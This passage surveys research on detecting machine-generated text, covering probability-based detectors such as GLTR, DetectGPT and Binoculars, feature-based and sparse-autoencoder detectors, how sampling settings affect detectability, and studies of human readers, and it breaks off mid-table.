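Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built *GLTR* (Giant Language model Test Room), a public tool that showed readers how highly a language model ranked each word in a text. They reasoned that most generators avoid improbable tokens to keep their text fluent, so low-ranked words should be rarer in generated text than in human text. The tool scored texts with either the smallest GPT-2 or BERT, a network that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it.

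GLTR colours a word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. In the sentence about oranges, "of" and "and" would be green, "oranges" and "diesel" yellow, and "smelled" red. Every word in the sentence about the timetable would be green. Charts above the text summarise the ranks, probabilities and entropies, and pointing at a word shows the five most likely words for that position. GPT-2's unicorn story has no purple words after the prompt and very few red ones, while a *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract have far more of both.

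Gehrmann and colleagues then tested whether the colours could separate texts without a reader. They took 50 texts from each of six sources. The human texts were children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. The generated texts came from GPT-2 with two settings that favour likely words, and from Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automated system for reporting local sport and elections. They trained a simple classifier on the share of each colour in texts from four sources and tested it on the other two. Its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability and 0.63 for a classifier that counted individual words. Human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did.

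In the test with readers, 35 students in a university course on language processing judged five plain texts, saw a short tutorial, and then judged five coloured ones, with 90 seconds for each round. Three of every five texts were generated. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%, but the plain texts always came first, so the tutorial and practice may account for some of the improvement. A student who called every text generated would have scored 60%, which is higher than the students' accuracy on the plain texts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) adds that GLTR makes it easier to flag a text as very likely synthetic than to be confident that it isn't.

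Some students also noticed things that the colours don't measure. One generated text repeated the name Pérez and never switched to "he", though centering theory predicts that a human writer would.

The AUROC of 0.87 depends on the human texts as much as on the generated ones. Children's books and scientific abstracts differ from the web pages that GPT-2 learned from, so they would contain many low-ranked words whoever wrote them. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) took their human text from the same kind of web pages as GPT-2's training data. Counts in four rank bins, with slightly different limits, had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.56, and they think the choice of human text is the likely reason. It seems unlikely to be the only reason. One of their generated sets used only the top 40 tokens of the same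 model that did the scoring, so any word ranked below 100th should have marked a text as human, yet the AUROC for that set was 0.52.

### Correcting for the subject

Raw perplexity depends on what a text is about as well as how it is written. An essay on an obscure subject scores high even if a machine wrote it, especially because the detector doesn't have the request that produced it. Later methods try to remove this effect by comparing each text's score with an estimate of what would be normal for that text.

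DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, compares a text with altered copies of itself. A program makes small changes to the wording, and the scoring model measures how much less probable the text becomes on average:

$$d(x)=\log P(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here *x* is the text and each $\tilde{x}_i$ is an altered copy. If a generated text has a log-probability of −100 and three copies have −105, −108 and −111, the copies average −108 and *d* is 8. A human text might have −140 and its copies −137, −139 and −144, which average −140 and give a *d* of 0. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) explains that a generated text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so most changes make it less probable. In human writing, some changes replace an unusual word with a more likely one. Mathematically, *d*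 tests for negative curvature, the downward bend of a surface around a peak.

DetectGPT has to score many altered copies of every text. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison without scoring copies. At each position, it takes the log-probability of the actual token and subtracts the average log-probability of the tokens that a model could have chosen there.

Binoculars, from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), uses two related models, *A* and *B*. It divides *B*'s log-perplexity on the text by a cross-entropy, which measures how improbable *A*'s likely next tokens are according to *B*:

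$$\text{score}=\frac{-\sum_t \log P_B(w_t\mid w_{<t})}{-\sum_t\sum_v P_A(v\mid w_{<t})\,\log P_B(v\mid w_{<t})}$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position *t*, $w_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and *v* ranges over the vocabulary. Both the numerator and the denominator tend to rise when the subject is obscure. Two texts with a numerator of 3.6 per token have the same perplexity, but their scores can differ. If the denominator is 4.0, the score is 0.9, and the text is a little more predictable than a model's own choices would be. If the denominator is 3.0, the score is 1.2, which suggests that a person wrote the text.

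TOCSIN, a 2024 method by Ma and Wang, relies on what they call token cohesiveness. As PromptLayer's *Can AI Really Write?* (2024) describes the idea, a model chooses each word in light of everything before it, so its words should be more tightly linked than a person's, and deleting a few should change the meaning more. A text can have tight links between nearby words and still drift off topic, as the ferry passage does, so this idea is compatible with the old complaint that machine text lacks coherence. The program makes ten copies of a text, each with about 1.5% of the words missing, uses another network to estimate how hard it is to recover the original from them, and adjusts an existing detector's score based on that estimate.

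TOCSIN's adjustment did not reliably improve detection when Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) added it to Fast-DetectGPT in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*. They tested it on three collections of texts. The AUROC rose by less than one point on one collection and fell by about one point on each of the others. This suggests that TOCSIN's measure of the links between words adds little to a score that already uses word probabilities, though it doesn't show that generated words are loosely linked.

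### Counting features by hand

Detectors can also count features of the text directly, without a scoring model. In *Feature-based detection of automated language models*, Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021) chose features based on the known faults of generators. They measured repetition by counting the words and short phrases that carried over from one sentence to the next. They also measured how much of a text came from lists of the most common English words. They assessed variety of expression by tracking parts of speech, names, and the different ways a text referred to the same person or thing. Their coherence features included Barzilay and Lapata's entity grid and a version of Badaskar and colleagues' topical redundancy. They used a small neural network to combine the results.

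The table shows the AUROC for all the features together and for each of four feature groups alone. "Top 40" means the generator could sample only from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, while "full" means it could sample any token.

| Generator | All features | Vocabulary | Repetition | Topical redundancy | Entity grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, full | 0.964 | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.774 |
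| GPT-2 largest, full | 0.836 | 0.751 | 0.716 | 0.753 | 0.636 |
| GPT-2 small, top 40 | 0.975 | 0.901 | 0.822 | 0.842 | 0.643 |
| GPT-2 largest, top 40 | 0.932 | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.629 |
| GPT-3 | 0.859 | 0.667 | 0.679 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Grover | 0.767 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.648 | 0.600 |

The entity grid was weak on every generator. Topical redundancy did surprisingly well, but it may have partly measured length. Its features include the total information lost when the program compresses the table of words and sentences, which tends to grow with the text. Counts of characters, words and sentences alone reached 0.910 on the small GPT-2. On the two top-40 sets, a classifier using only weighted word counts beat the full set of features, with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.972.

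How the features differed between human and generated text also depended on the sampling setting. A detector trained on text from the small GPT-2 with full sampling had an AUROC of 0.302 on top-40 text from the same model, which means that in about 70% of pairs of one human and one generated text, it ranked the human text as more machine-like.

### When generated text is the less predictable

The difference in predictability between human and machine text can also reverse. This happened in Tian and colleagues' paraphrased news, and with some newer generators it happens without any editing. Tang and colleagues tested detectors on text from eight open-weight models, including four from 2025. For each model, they compared about 250 generated texts with human texts on the same prompts. They scored the texts with Falcon-7B, a model from 2023, and its instruction-tuned version. The last column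 shows their own method, which measures the benefit of context.

| Generator | Average log-probability | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means that text from GPT-OSS-20B was almost always less predictable to Falcon than the human text, so a detector with the opposite rule would have scored 0.97. But the opposite rule would have failed on GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same developer. Predictability still differs between human and machine text, but a person with a single text of unknown origin doesn't know whether higher or lower predictability suggests a machine wrote it.

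Vocabulary probably explains part of the reversal. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) built the collection these texts come from and analysed it using 14 hand-made features in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. The generated texts had more even word frequencies than the human texts, and their lexical diversity was on average two standard deviations above the human level. Fröhling and Zubiaga had expected machine text to be less varied. A text with varied vocabulary can be fluent and on topic but still contain words that an older scoring model rates as unlikely.

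A classifier using the 14 features was 91.7% accurate on text from all eight generators combined, where guessing would give 50%, but only 79.5% accurate on GPT-OSS-120B. In a smaller test on newer proprietary models, Shan and colleagues got 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. Simple counts still separate much of this text from human writing, though with too many errors to determine who wrote a particular document.

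The context-gain method, Context Perturbation Discrepancy, calculates each token's log-probability twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only the previous token. Suppose "harbour" has a probability of 0.02 after a page about ferries but 0.0001 after "the" alone. The context raises its log-probability by ln(200), or about 5.3. The method then subtracts the average gain of all the tokens the scoring model could have chosen there, weighted by their probabilities. If that average is 4.0, "harbour" contributes 1.3. The detector adds up these differences over the text and divides the sum by the spread that the model's own probabilities would produce. A high result suggests that a machine wrote the text.

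The method seems to work mainly by finding words that are uncommon in general but suit the passage, and less by detecting links between neighbouring words. When Tang and colleagues replaced the one-token context with a single fixed list of average token probabilities, the AUROC fell only from 0.95 to 0.93 on Shan and colleagues' collection and by less than two points on the two others.

Older detection scores do better on older generators. Binoculars, for example, had an AUROC of 0.91 on HART, another collection, which uses models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its AUROC was 0.68 on DetectRL-X, which includes DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars missed 14% of the generated texts in HART and 91% in DetectRL-X, while context gain missed 7% and 34%.

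Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, also found that more elaborate scores such as Binoculars had no consistent advantage over average log-probability. On EvoBench, a collection covering six model families, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.82 and Binoculars had 0.73. On RAID, a collection from 2024, the AUROCs were 0.78 and 0.72, but at a 5% false positive rate average log-probability caught only 8% of the generated texts, while Binoculars caught 37%.

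Jiang and colleagues' detector compares a text's probability under two soft prompts, which are short strings of numbers placed in front of the text like an instruction. One is trained to make generated text more probable, and the other to make human text more probable. The detector classifies a new text by which prompt raises its probability more. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on EvoBench and 0.96 on RAID, although its training examples came from a different collection. Unlike the older scores, it needs labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that generated text is more predictable in general.

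Wording at least provides evidence early in a text. On HART, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.88 from the first 64 tokens and 0.96 from the first 256. Sixty-four tokens is only a few sentences, which would leave little room for the topic to drift.

### Looking inside a detector

Neural detectors can use any regularity in their training texts, and their scores don't show which ones they used. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a sparse autoencoder. This network converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Dugan and colleagues had another model describe each feature in words, then checked whether the description predicted when the feature was active.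 They trained a simple classifier on the features that passed.

Most of the strongest features were very specific. The table gives examples from a detector for peer reviews of machine-learning papers and shows how many human and generated reviews each feature was active in.

| Feature | Human reviews | Generated reviews | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 | Machine |
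| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 | Machine |
| Double colons after bold headings | 11 | 54,293 | Machine |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 | Human |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 | Human |

None of these features is a mistake, and a review that calls an experiment thorough and stays on its subject can still look machine-written. But the formatting features show how fragile such evidence can be, since a different prompt could easily remove a pair of colons. The trained detectors were almost perfect on these reviews, which Dugan and colleagues took as a sign that the data contained shortcuts. The generators were models from 2024, so current models may tend to use different words.

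On more varied text, classifiers built this way had AUROCs of up to 0.96 on one unfamiliar test set and 0.95 on RAID, compared with 0.87 and 0.85 for Binoculars. The best ones used features from a model not trained to detect generated text, and only the final classifier was trained on labelled examples. Some of the leading features were clues to the type of document, such as web-page code and software licences, so even a good score on unfamiliar text may depend partly on subject matter.

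To test whether the features drove the detectors' decisions, Dugan and colleagues asked a model to rewrite generated texts. When they asked only for a text to sound more human, the classification changed in at most 8.7% of cases. When the request listed the active features and the model revised the text three times, the classification changed in 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the detector and the type of text. These revisions changed fewer than 40% of the tokens.

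## How do sampling choices trade one cue for the other?

The sampling rule controls how often a model picks unlikely words. If it picks many, some will be wrong for the passage, and readers notice the resulting contradictions and changes of subject. If it picks few, the text relies heavily on common words, which readers hardly notice but a program can count. Reducing the number of unlikely words can therefore make a model's text look more human to a reader but more machine-like to a detector.

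### The rules

A language model first gives every token a score, $u_i$, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature, *T*, is a number that divides the scores before this step:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

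Two other rules cut tokens out altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both then rescale what is left. If *V* is the set of tokens kept, the new probabilities are

$$p'_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in V}p_j}\ \text{ for } i\in V,\qquad p'_i=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

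Suppose a model is given "This morning the ferry was" and assigns the next word a probability of 0.40 for "late", 0.25 for "full", 0.15 for "early", 0.10 for "empty" and 0.05 for "noisy". The remaining 0.05 is split equally among a tail of 1,000 unlikely words. The table shows what each rule does with these numbers.

| Rule | late | full | early | empty | noisy | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
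| Untruncated, *T* = 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| *T* = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| *T* = 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Top-p keeps four words here because their probabilities add up to exactly 0.90. Both cuts also remove "noisy", a good word for a ferry. If every position had these same probabilities and no cut were applied, 200 draws would take about ten tokens from the tail, and the chance of taking none would be about 1 in 30,000. Raising the temperature to 1.2 more than triples the tail's total probability because each of its thousand words gains a little.

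Penalties work differently, by making a word less likely once the text has used it. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount *α* from a token's score for each earlier use, and a presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount *β* as soon as the token has appeared once. If $c_i$ counts the earlier uses, the new score is

$$u'_i=u_i-\alpha c_i-\beta\,[c_i>0]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. With *α* = 0.5 and no presence penalty, a word that has appeared four times loses 2 points, which makes its odds about seven times worse. Software for open models usually offers a repetition penalty instead, which divides the score of any used token by a constant such as 1.2. (If the score is negative, the software multiplies, so that the penalty always lowers it.) All these penalties also fall on words like "the" and "of", which no writer can avoid repeating.

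### Too much of the tail, or too little

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), while studying why a good model could write such bad text. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and let it continue for up to 200 tokens. The table shows GPT-2's own perplexity on the results and how often a passage ended in a loop, with a phrase occurring at least three times in a row.

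| Text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, with *T* = 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |
| Untruncated | 22.7 | 0.2% |

Human text lies between the two extremes. GPT-2's continuations of the unicorn prompt show how text fails at each. With beam search, which tracks several partial continuations and looks for the most probable complete one, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university until it reached the length limit. With untruncated sampling, it introduced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", who say "Lunch, marge."

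Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability the model gave to the next repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. A rule that always favours probable tokens will therefore stay in a loop once one starts. They argued that people don't write like this because people avoid stating the obvious, so human text regularly uses less probable words that carry information.

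At the other extreme, the problem is what they called the unreliable tail. Tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they are likely enough to come up regularly, and the model is poor at distinguishing unusual tokens from absurd ones. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved that a cut-off can exclude impossible tokens. If a model overestimates probabilities by no more than some limit, any token it rates above that limit must have a real chance of occurring in that position, though it may still be a poor choice for the passage.

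Because of exposure bias, a single bad token can cause the text to drift off topic. Excluding the least likely tokens from sampling makes this rarer but doesn't prevent it. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' examples, a story about stranded whales, nucleus sampling produced fluent text that drifted to seabirds.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" argues for top-p over top-k because the number of sensible next words keeps changing. If a model gives "morning" a probability of 0.8 and "day" 0.1 after "The ferry leaves at seven each", a top-p of 0.9 keeps only those two words, while a top-k of 40 also keeps 38 poor candidates. Where hundreds of nouns would fit, the same top-k excludes most of them.

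People often use those excluded words. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over fiction, news and Wikipedia articles and counted how many of the human writers' tokens each truncation rule would have excluded. A top-k of 10 excluded 18% of them, and a top-k of 50 or a top-p of 0.9 excluded about 8%. The excluded tokens were mostly in content words. In a separate test on GPT-2 models, a top-k of 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words and 12% of those in function words.

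Their figures also qualify the idea that the tail is unreliable. Each sampling rule excluded about the same share of human tokens as of probability. A top-p of 0.9, for example, in practice removed about 8% of the probability and about 9% of the human tokens. When continuing human text, these models therefore put about the right total probability on unlikely words. The problem is probably which of those words is drawn. A person who writes that the ferry was Norwegian has a particular ferry in mind and will write a next sentence that fits it, whereas a model that draws "Norwegian" by chance may go on to discuss Norway.

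### One test for both cues

Holtzman and colleagues also scored the rules on both cues at once. For each rule, they collected ratings from 20 people on how typical each of 200 texts seemed. A classifier then tried to separate human from generated text using only these ratings and the model's probabilities. A score near 1 means the classifier can't tell them apart. Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95 scored 0.97, and untruncated sampling scored 0.67. A top-k of 40 scored 0.19, and a top-k of 640 scored 0.94.

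These scores overstate how well the truncated rules do, because the researchers had to mix a tenth of the original probabilities back in to get them. In a first attempt without this step, top-k and nucleus sampling both scored nearly 0, even though people preferred their text. Under strict truncation, many human texts contain a word the generator could never have produced. A classifier with access to the exact generator, which real detectors rarely have, needs only one such word to recognize a text as human.

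### Readers and a detector on the same texts

Ippolito and colleagues found that people and automatic classifiers differed in which GPT-2 Large text they detected most easily. The researchers generated text under three sampling rules (top-k of 40, top-p of 0.96 and no truncation), starting each sample from a single word of human text. For each rule, they fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on roughly 200,000 generated excerpts and as many human-written ones, each up to 192 tokens long.

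The first human raters were crowd workers, who scored around 50%, no better than guessing. The next were 22 university students, who went through ten examples as a group before starting. Each student saw the first 16 tokens of an excerpt, made a guess, and could revise it each time more of the text appeared. The table gives results for the full 192 tokens on balanced sets, where random guessing scores 0.50. The word-count column is for a simple classifier that uses only how often each token occurs.

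| Sampling rule | BERT, accuracy | BERT, AUROC | Word counts, accuracy | Students, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Untruncated | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Top-k text was the easiest for the detector to identify and the hardest for the students. A program can detect it without understanding a sentence because top-k concentrates its probability on fewer words, as the word-count column shows. At the first position after the opening word, top-k put 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, whereas the other two rules and human writers spread the same share over at least 1,100.

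The detector and the students disagreed about two machine-written excerpts. The first, produced with nucleus sampling, drifted from Alabama to Atlanta and called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital". The students recognised it as generated, but the detector took it for human writing. The second, produced with top-k sampling, was a smooth, dull account of the growth of art academies, which the students took for human writing and the detector correctly identified as generated.

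Ippolito and colleagues report that people generally get better at detection, and programs worse, as more unlikely words become available. Their table only partly supports this. The students did worse on untruncated text than on nucleus text, although untruncated sampling allows the most unlikely words. The detector's AUROC was also higher for untruncated text, though its accuracy was slightly lower.

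The student figures come from a small sample of 50 excerpts for each rule, with 75 judgements of top-k excerpts, 74 of nucleus excerpts and 87 of untruncated ones. The six-point gap between nucleus and untruncated text could easily be chance, and the researchers treat those two as equally difficult. The 13-point gap between top-k and nucleus is more convincing, but up to three students judged the same excerpt, so the judgements provide less evidence than their number suggests. Individual students also varied widely. Scarecrow, a 2021 project in which readers marked errors in generated text, adds support from a larger model, since sampling settings strongly changed the error rates in GPT-3's output.

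Detectors trained on text from one rule often failed on another. The table gives the percentage accuracy of BERT on 192-token excerpts.

| Trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1 | 57.1 | 43.8 |
| Nucleus | 79.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Untruncated | 47.8 | 63.7 | 81.7 |
| All three | 88.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 |

The detector trained on top-k text did worse than chance on untruncated text. It had probably learned to treat a surplus of common words as a sign of machine writing, so it classified text with many rare words as human. On a set in which about half the texts were generated, it put the average probability of machine authorship at only 14.5%. Training on nucleus text was the best compromise, because that text has a little of both faults.

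The trade between the two cues holds for moderate settings, but some decoding rules do badly on both. Garcés Arias and colleagues classified 1.8 million generated texts using only two features, predictability and the variety of short phrases. Text from beam search was the easiest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.997. It also had the lowest quality in a set of 300 human ratings, scoring 2.0 out of 5 against 3.3 for human text. Across all those ratings, quality and detectability were almost unrelated. Loosening the top-p cutoff from 0.6 to 0.95 did help text evade the classifiers, but the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.935, which still leaves most of the text detectable.

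### Penalties for repetition

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID* partly to test how detectors handle unfamiliar settings. They generated text from 11 models in eight genres, using both greedy decoding and untruncated sampling, and for open models they also generated versions with a repetition penalty of 1.2. They set each detector's threshold to aim for a false positive rate of 5%. The table shows the percentage of generated texts that three of the detectors caught. GPTZero and Originality are commercial products. Unlike the base models, the chat models had post-training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.

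| Detector | Open models | Greedy | Greedy, penalty | Sampling | Sampling, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Base | 99.9 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 0.6 |
| Originality | Base | 99.9 | 64.1 | 89.0 | 51.2 |
| GPTZero | Base | 74.7 | 34.6 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| Binoculars | Chat | 99.9 | 86.6 | 99.7 | 60.6 |
| Originality | Chat | 98.6 | 86.3 | 97.7 | 72.5 |
| GPTZero | Chat | 98.8 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 82.5 |

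For base models, Binoculars went from catching nearly all the machine-written text to catching almost none, though no one had edited or paraphrased it. The penalty made every detector here perform worse on both kinds of model. For chat models, switching from greedy decoding to sampling made almost no difference without the penalty, but lowered the three detectors' scores by 11 to 26 points with it.

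A later experiment explains the near-zero figure. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) used one base model, Llama-3.2-3B, at 37 settings to write counterparts to 2,000 human texts from RAID. They used the generator itself as a scoring model, which gave the detectors an advantage. Human text had a perplexity of 14.3.

| Setting | Perplexity | Binoculars, AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC |
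|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| *T* = 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| *T* = 1.1 | 612 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Top-k, *k* = 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 547 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The AUROCs near 0 are another reversal, like the one with GPT-OSS-20B. The penalised text was far more surprising than human writing, so Binoculars classified it as human. Dubois and colleagues point out that a second threshold, for suspiciously high scores, would fix this. It wouldn't help Fast-DetectGPT, whose scores for human and penalised text overlapped almost completely.

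The penalty helps text evade detection programs but tends to make it easier for readers to spot. Stronger penalties and temperatures above 1 often produced nonsense, with broken grammar and even switches of language. A standard measure of vocabulary variety, the average number of words before repetition reaches a set level, was 95 for human text and 428 under the mildest penalty. The settings closest to human variety kept the text fluent, but with one of them, a top-k of 100, Binoculars still had an AUROC of 0.92.

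Detectors can learn to handle many settings if their training covers them. Dubois and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on a mixture of all the settings, and it was at least 95% accurate on every type. Similarly, *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that its detector, which analyses how token probabilities rise and fall along a text, scored above 0.95 in each of three sampling settings from RAID, while Binoculars dropped to 0.46 in one of them. But the RoBERTa detector had learned one set of human texts too closely. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human-written BBC articles in its test set with news from other outlets, its average accuracy fell to 72%.

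### Do the settings still matter for newer models?

Sampling choices matter less after post-training, because a post-trained model usually has few plausible next words. If "late" has a probability of 0.98, greedy decoding, a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1 will nearly always choose it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) tested this with science and mathematics exam questions. Changing the sampling rule typically lowered post-trained models' results by less than 10%, compared with as much as 31% for base models. That test scored answers rather than style, but *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1 in either of the two languages it covered.

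Post-training affects the variety of a model's outputs much more than sampling settings do. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much a model's outputs differ in meaning. Moving a base model from the recommended sampling settings to more cautious ones reduced this variety by 11% on average, while training the model on examples of step-by-step reasoning reduced it by 62%.

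Post-training therefore partly replaces truncation. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), even large models accumulate errors when they sample from their full probabilities, and either truncation or post-training lets them write long, coherent text but makes it less diverse. Instruction training, like lowering the temperature, also made models worse at predicting human text, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Reducing drift still makes text more predictable, but developers now make much of this tradeoff during training, and users can't undo it by changing a setting.

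Sampling settings can still affect detection of newer models. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) includes results for stories by GPT-5-chat, a version of OpenAI's 2025 model that still let users set the temperature. Detection by average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.57 when the stories were generated with a top-p of 0.96, and 0.67 with a temperature of 0.7. For news text from Gemma-7B, an older and smaller model, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.88. The increase for GPT-5-chat was about half as large, but this may be partly due to the different kinds of text.

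Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't let users change the temperature. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message rejecting any temperature other than 1. People running open models can still change it, and the loops of 2019 can return. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes models that keep returning to the same one or two lines of reasoning under greedy decoding or at a low temperature. Raising the temperature makes this less common but doesn't correct the underlying learning errors.

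Users also can't easily match the variety of human writing by raising the temperature. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) tested this with OLMo, an open model with public training data. Its continuations became as varied as the real ones only at a temperature of about 1.9. At that temperature, more of them fell outside the range of the real continuations, and a separate language model assigned them lower probability than the originals.

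## Can readers tell when a text was generated, and what do they look for?

Most readers haven't been able to reliably tell generated text from human writing since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. A few people who regularly edit generated text are right about nine times in ten. Untrained readers tend to judge by grammar and tone, which mislead them, while experienced readers recognise particular words and stock structures. Changes of subject helped readers identify text from GPT-2, but experienced readers rarely gave them as a reason in 2025.

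### Untrained readers

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested 780 crowd workers in the United States without any preparation. Each worker rated five passages on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes, each ending at a sentence break soon after 100 words. Some workers were tested on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and the others on GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

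Readers correctly identified whether a passage was written by a human or a machine 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. With GPT-3, readers judged about two thirds of all passages to be human-written. The readers tested with GPT-3 were about as confident as those tested with GPT-2, and both groups chose one of the "definitely" answers about half the time.

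Clark and colleagues then classified 150 of the GPT-3 group's explanations. Of the points readers made, 47% concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned meaning. The other 28% were beliefs about what machines can do. One reader decided that a person had written a GPT-3 story because they thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate's wish to be at home with his family. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence, such as spelling mistakes, which some attributed to a machine and others to a person.

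Another 1,170 workers received one of three short trainings before rating GPT-3 passages. In the first, they read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and to be wary of judging by grammar, spelling or style. In the second, they guessed whether each of three practice texts was human-written or generated, and saw the answer and an explanation after each. In the third, they saw each practice text paired with one from the other source and had to pick the generated one. Accuracy was 52% with instructions, 55% with examples and 53% with pairs. Only the examples made a statistically significant difference overall, and they made no significant difference within any single genre.

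The examples changed what people looked at. Half of their comments now concerned meaning, twice the earlier share, but their accuracy rose by only about five percentage points. A 100-word passage may have had too little drift for a careful reader to find. Ippolito and colleagues' students had done much better, but they read longer excerpts from a weaker model, GPT-2 Large.

### Finding the switch

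A much larger study later used the game in which a player had doubted that an obituary would mention tarot cards. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) analysed 21,646 judgements by 241 students taking a university course on artificial intelligence. Each passage had ten sentences. A person always wrote the first, and in about nine out of ten passages a model took over at some later point and wrote the rest. Players again read one sentence at a time until they suspected that a machine had written one.

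Players earned five points for stopping at the first generated sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early. If the model took over at the fifth sentence, a player who stopped at the seventh got three points.

Players identified the exact sentence where the model took over 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 1.31 for guessing. When a passage contained any generated text, they stopped on a generated sentence 72.3% of the time, though that is easy when the model takes over early.

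Dugan and colleagues usually generated text with GPT-2 XL, a top-p of 0.4 and a repetition penalty of 1.2, and varied one factor at a time. A higher score means that players found the text easier to recognize as generated.

| What changed | Genre | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size: GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL | Stories | 2.26, 1.65 |
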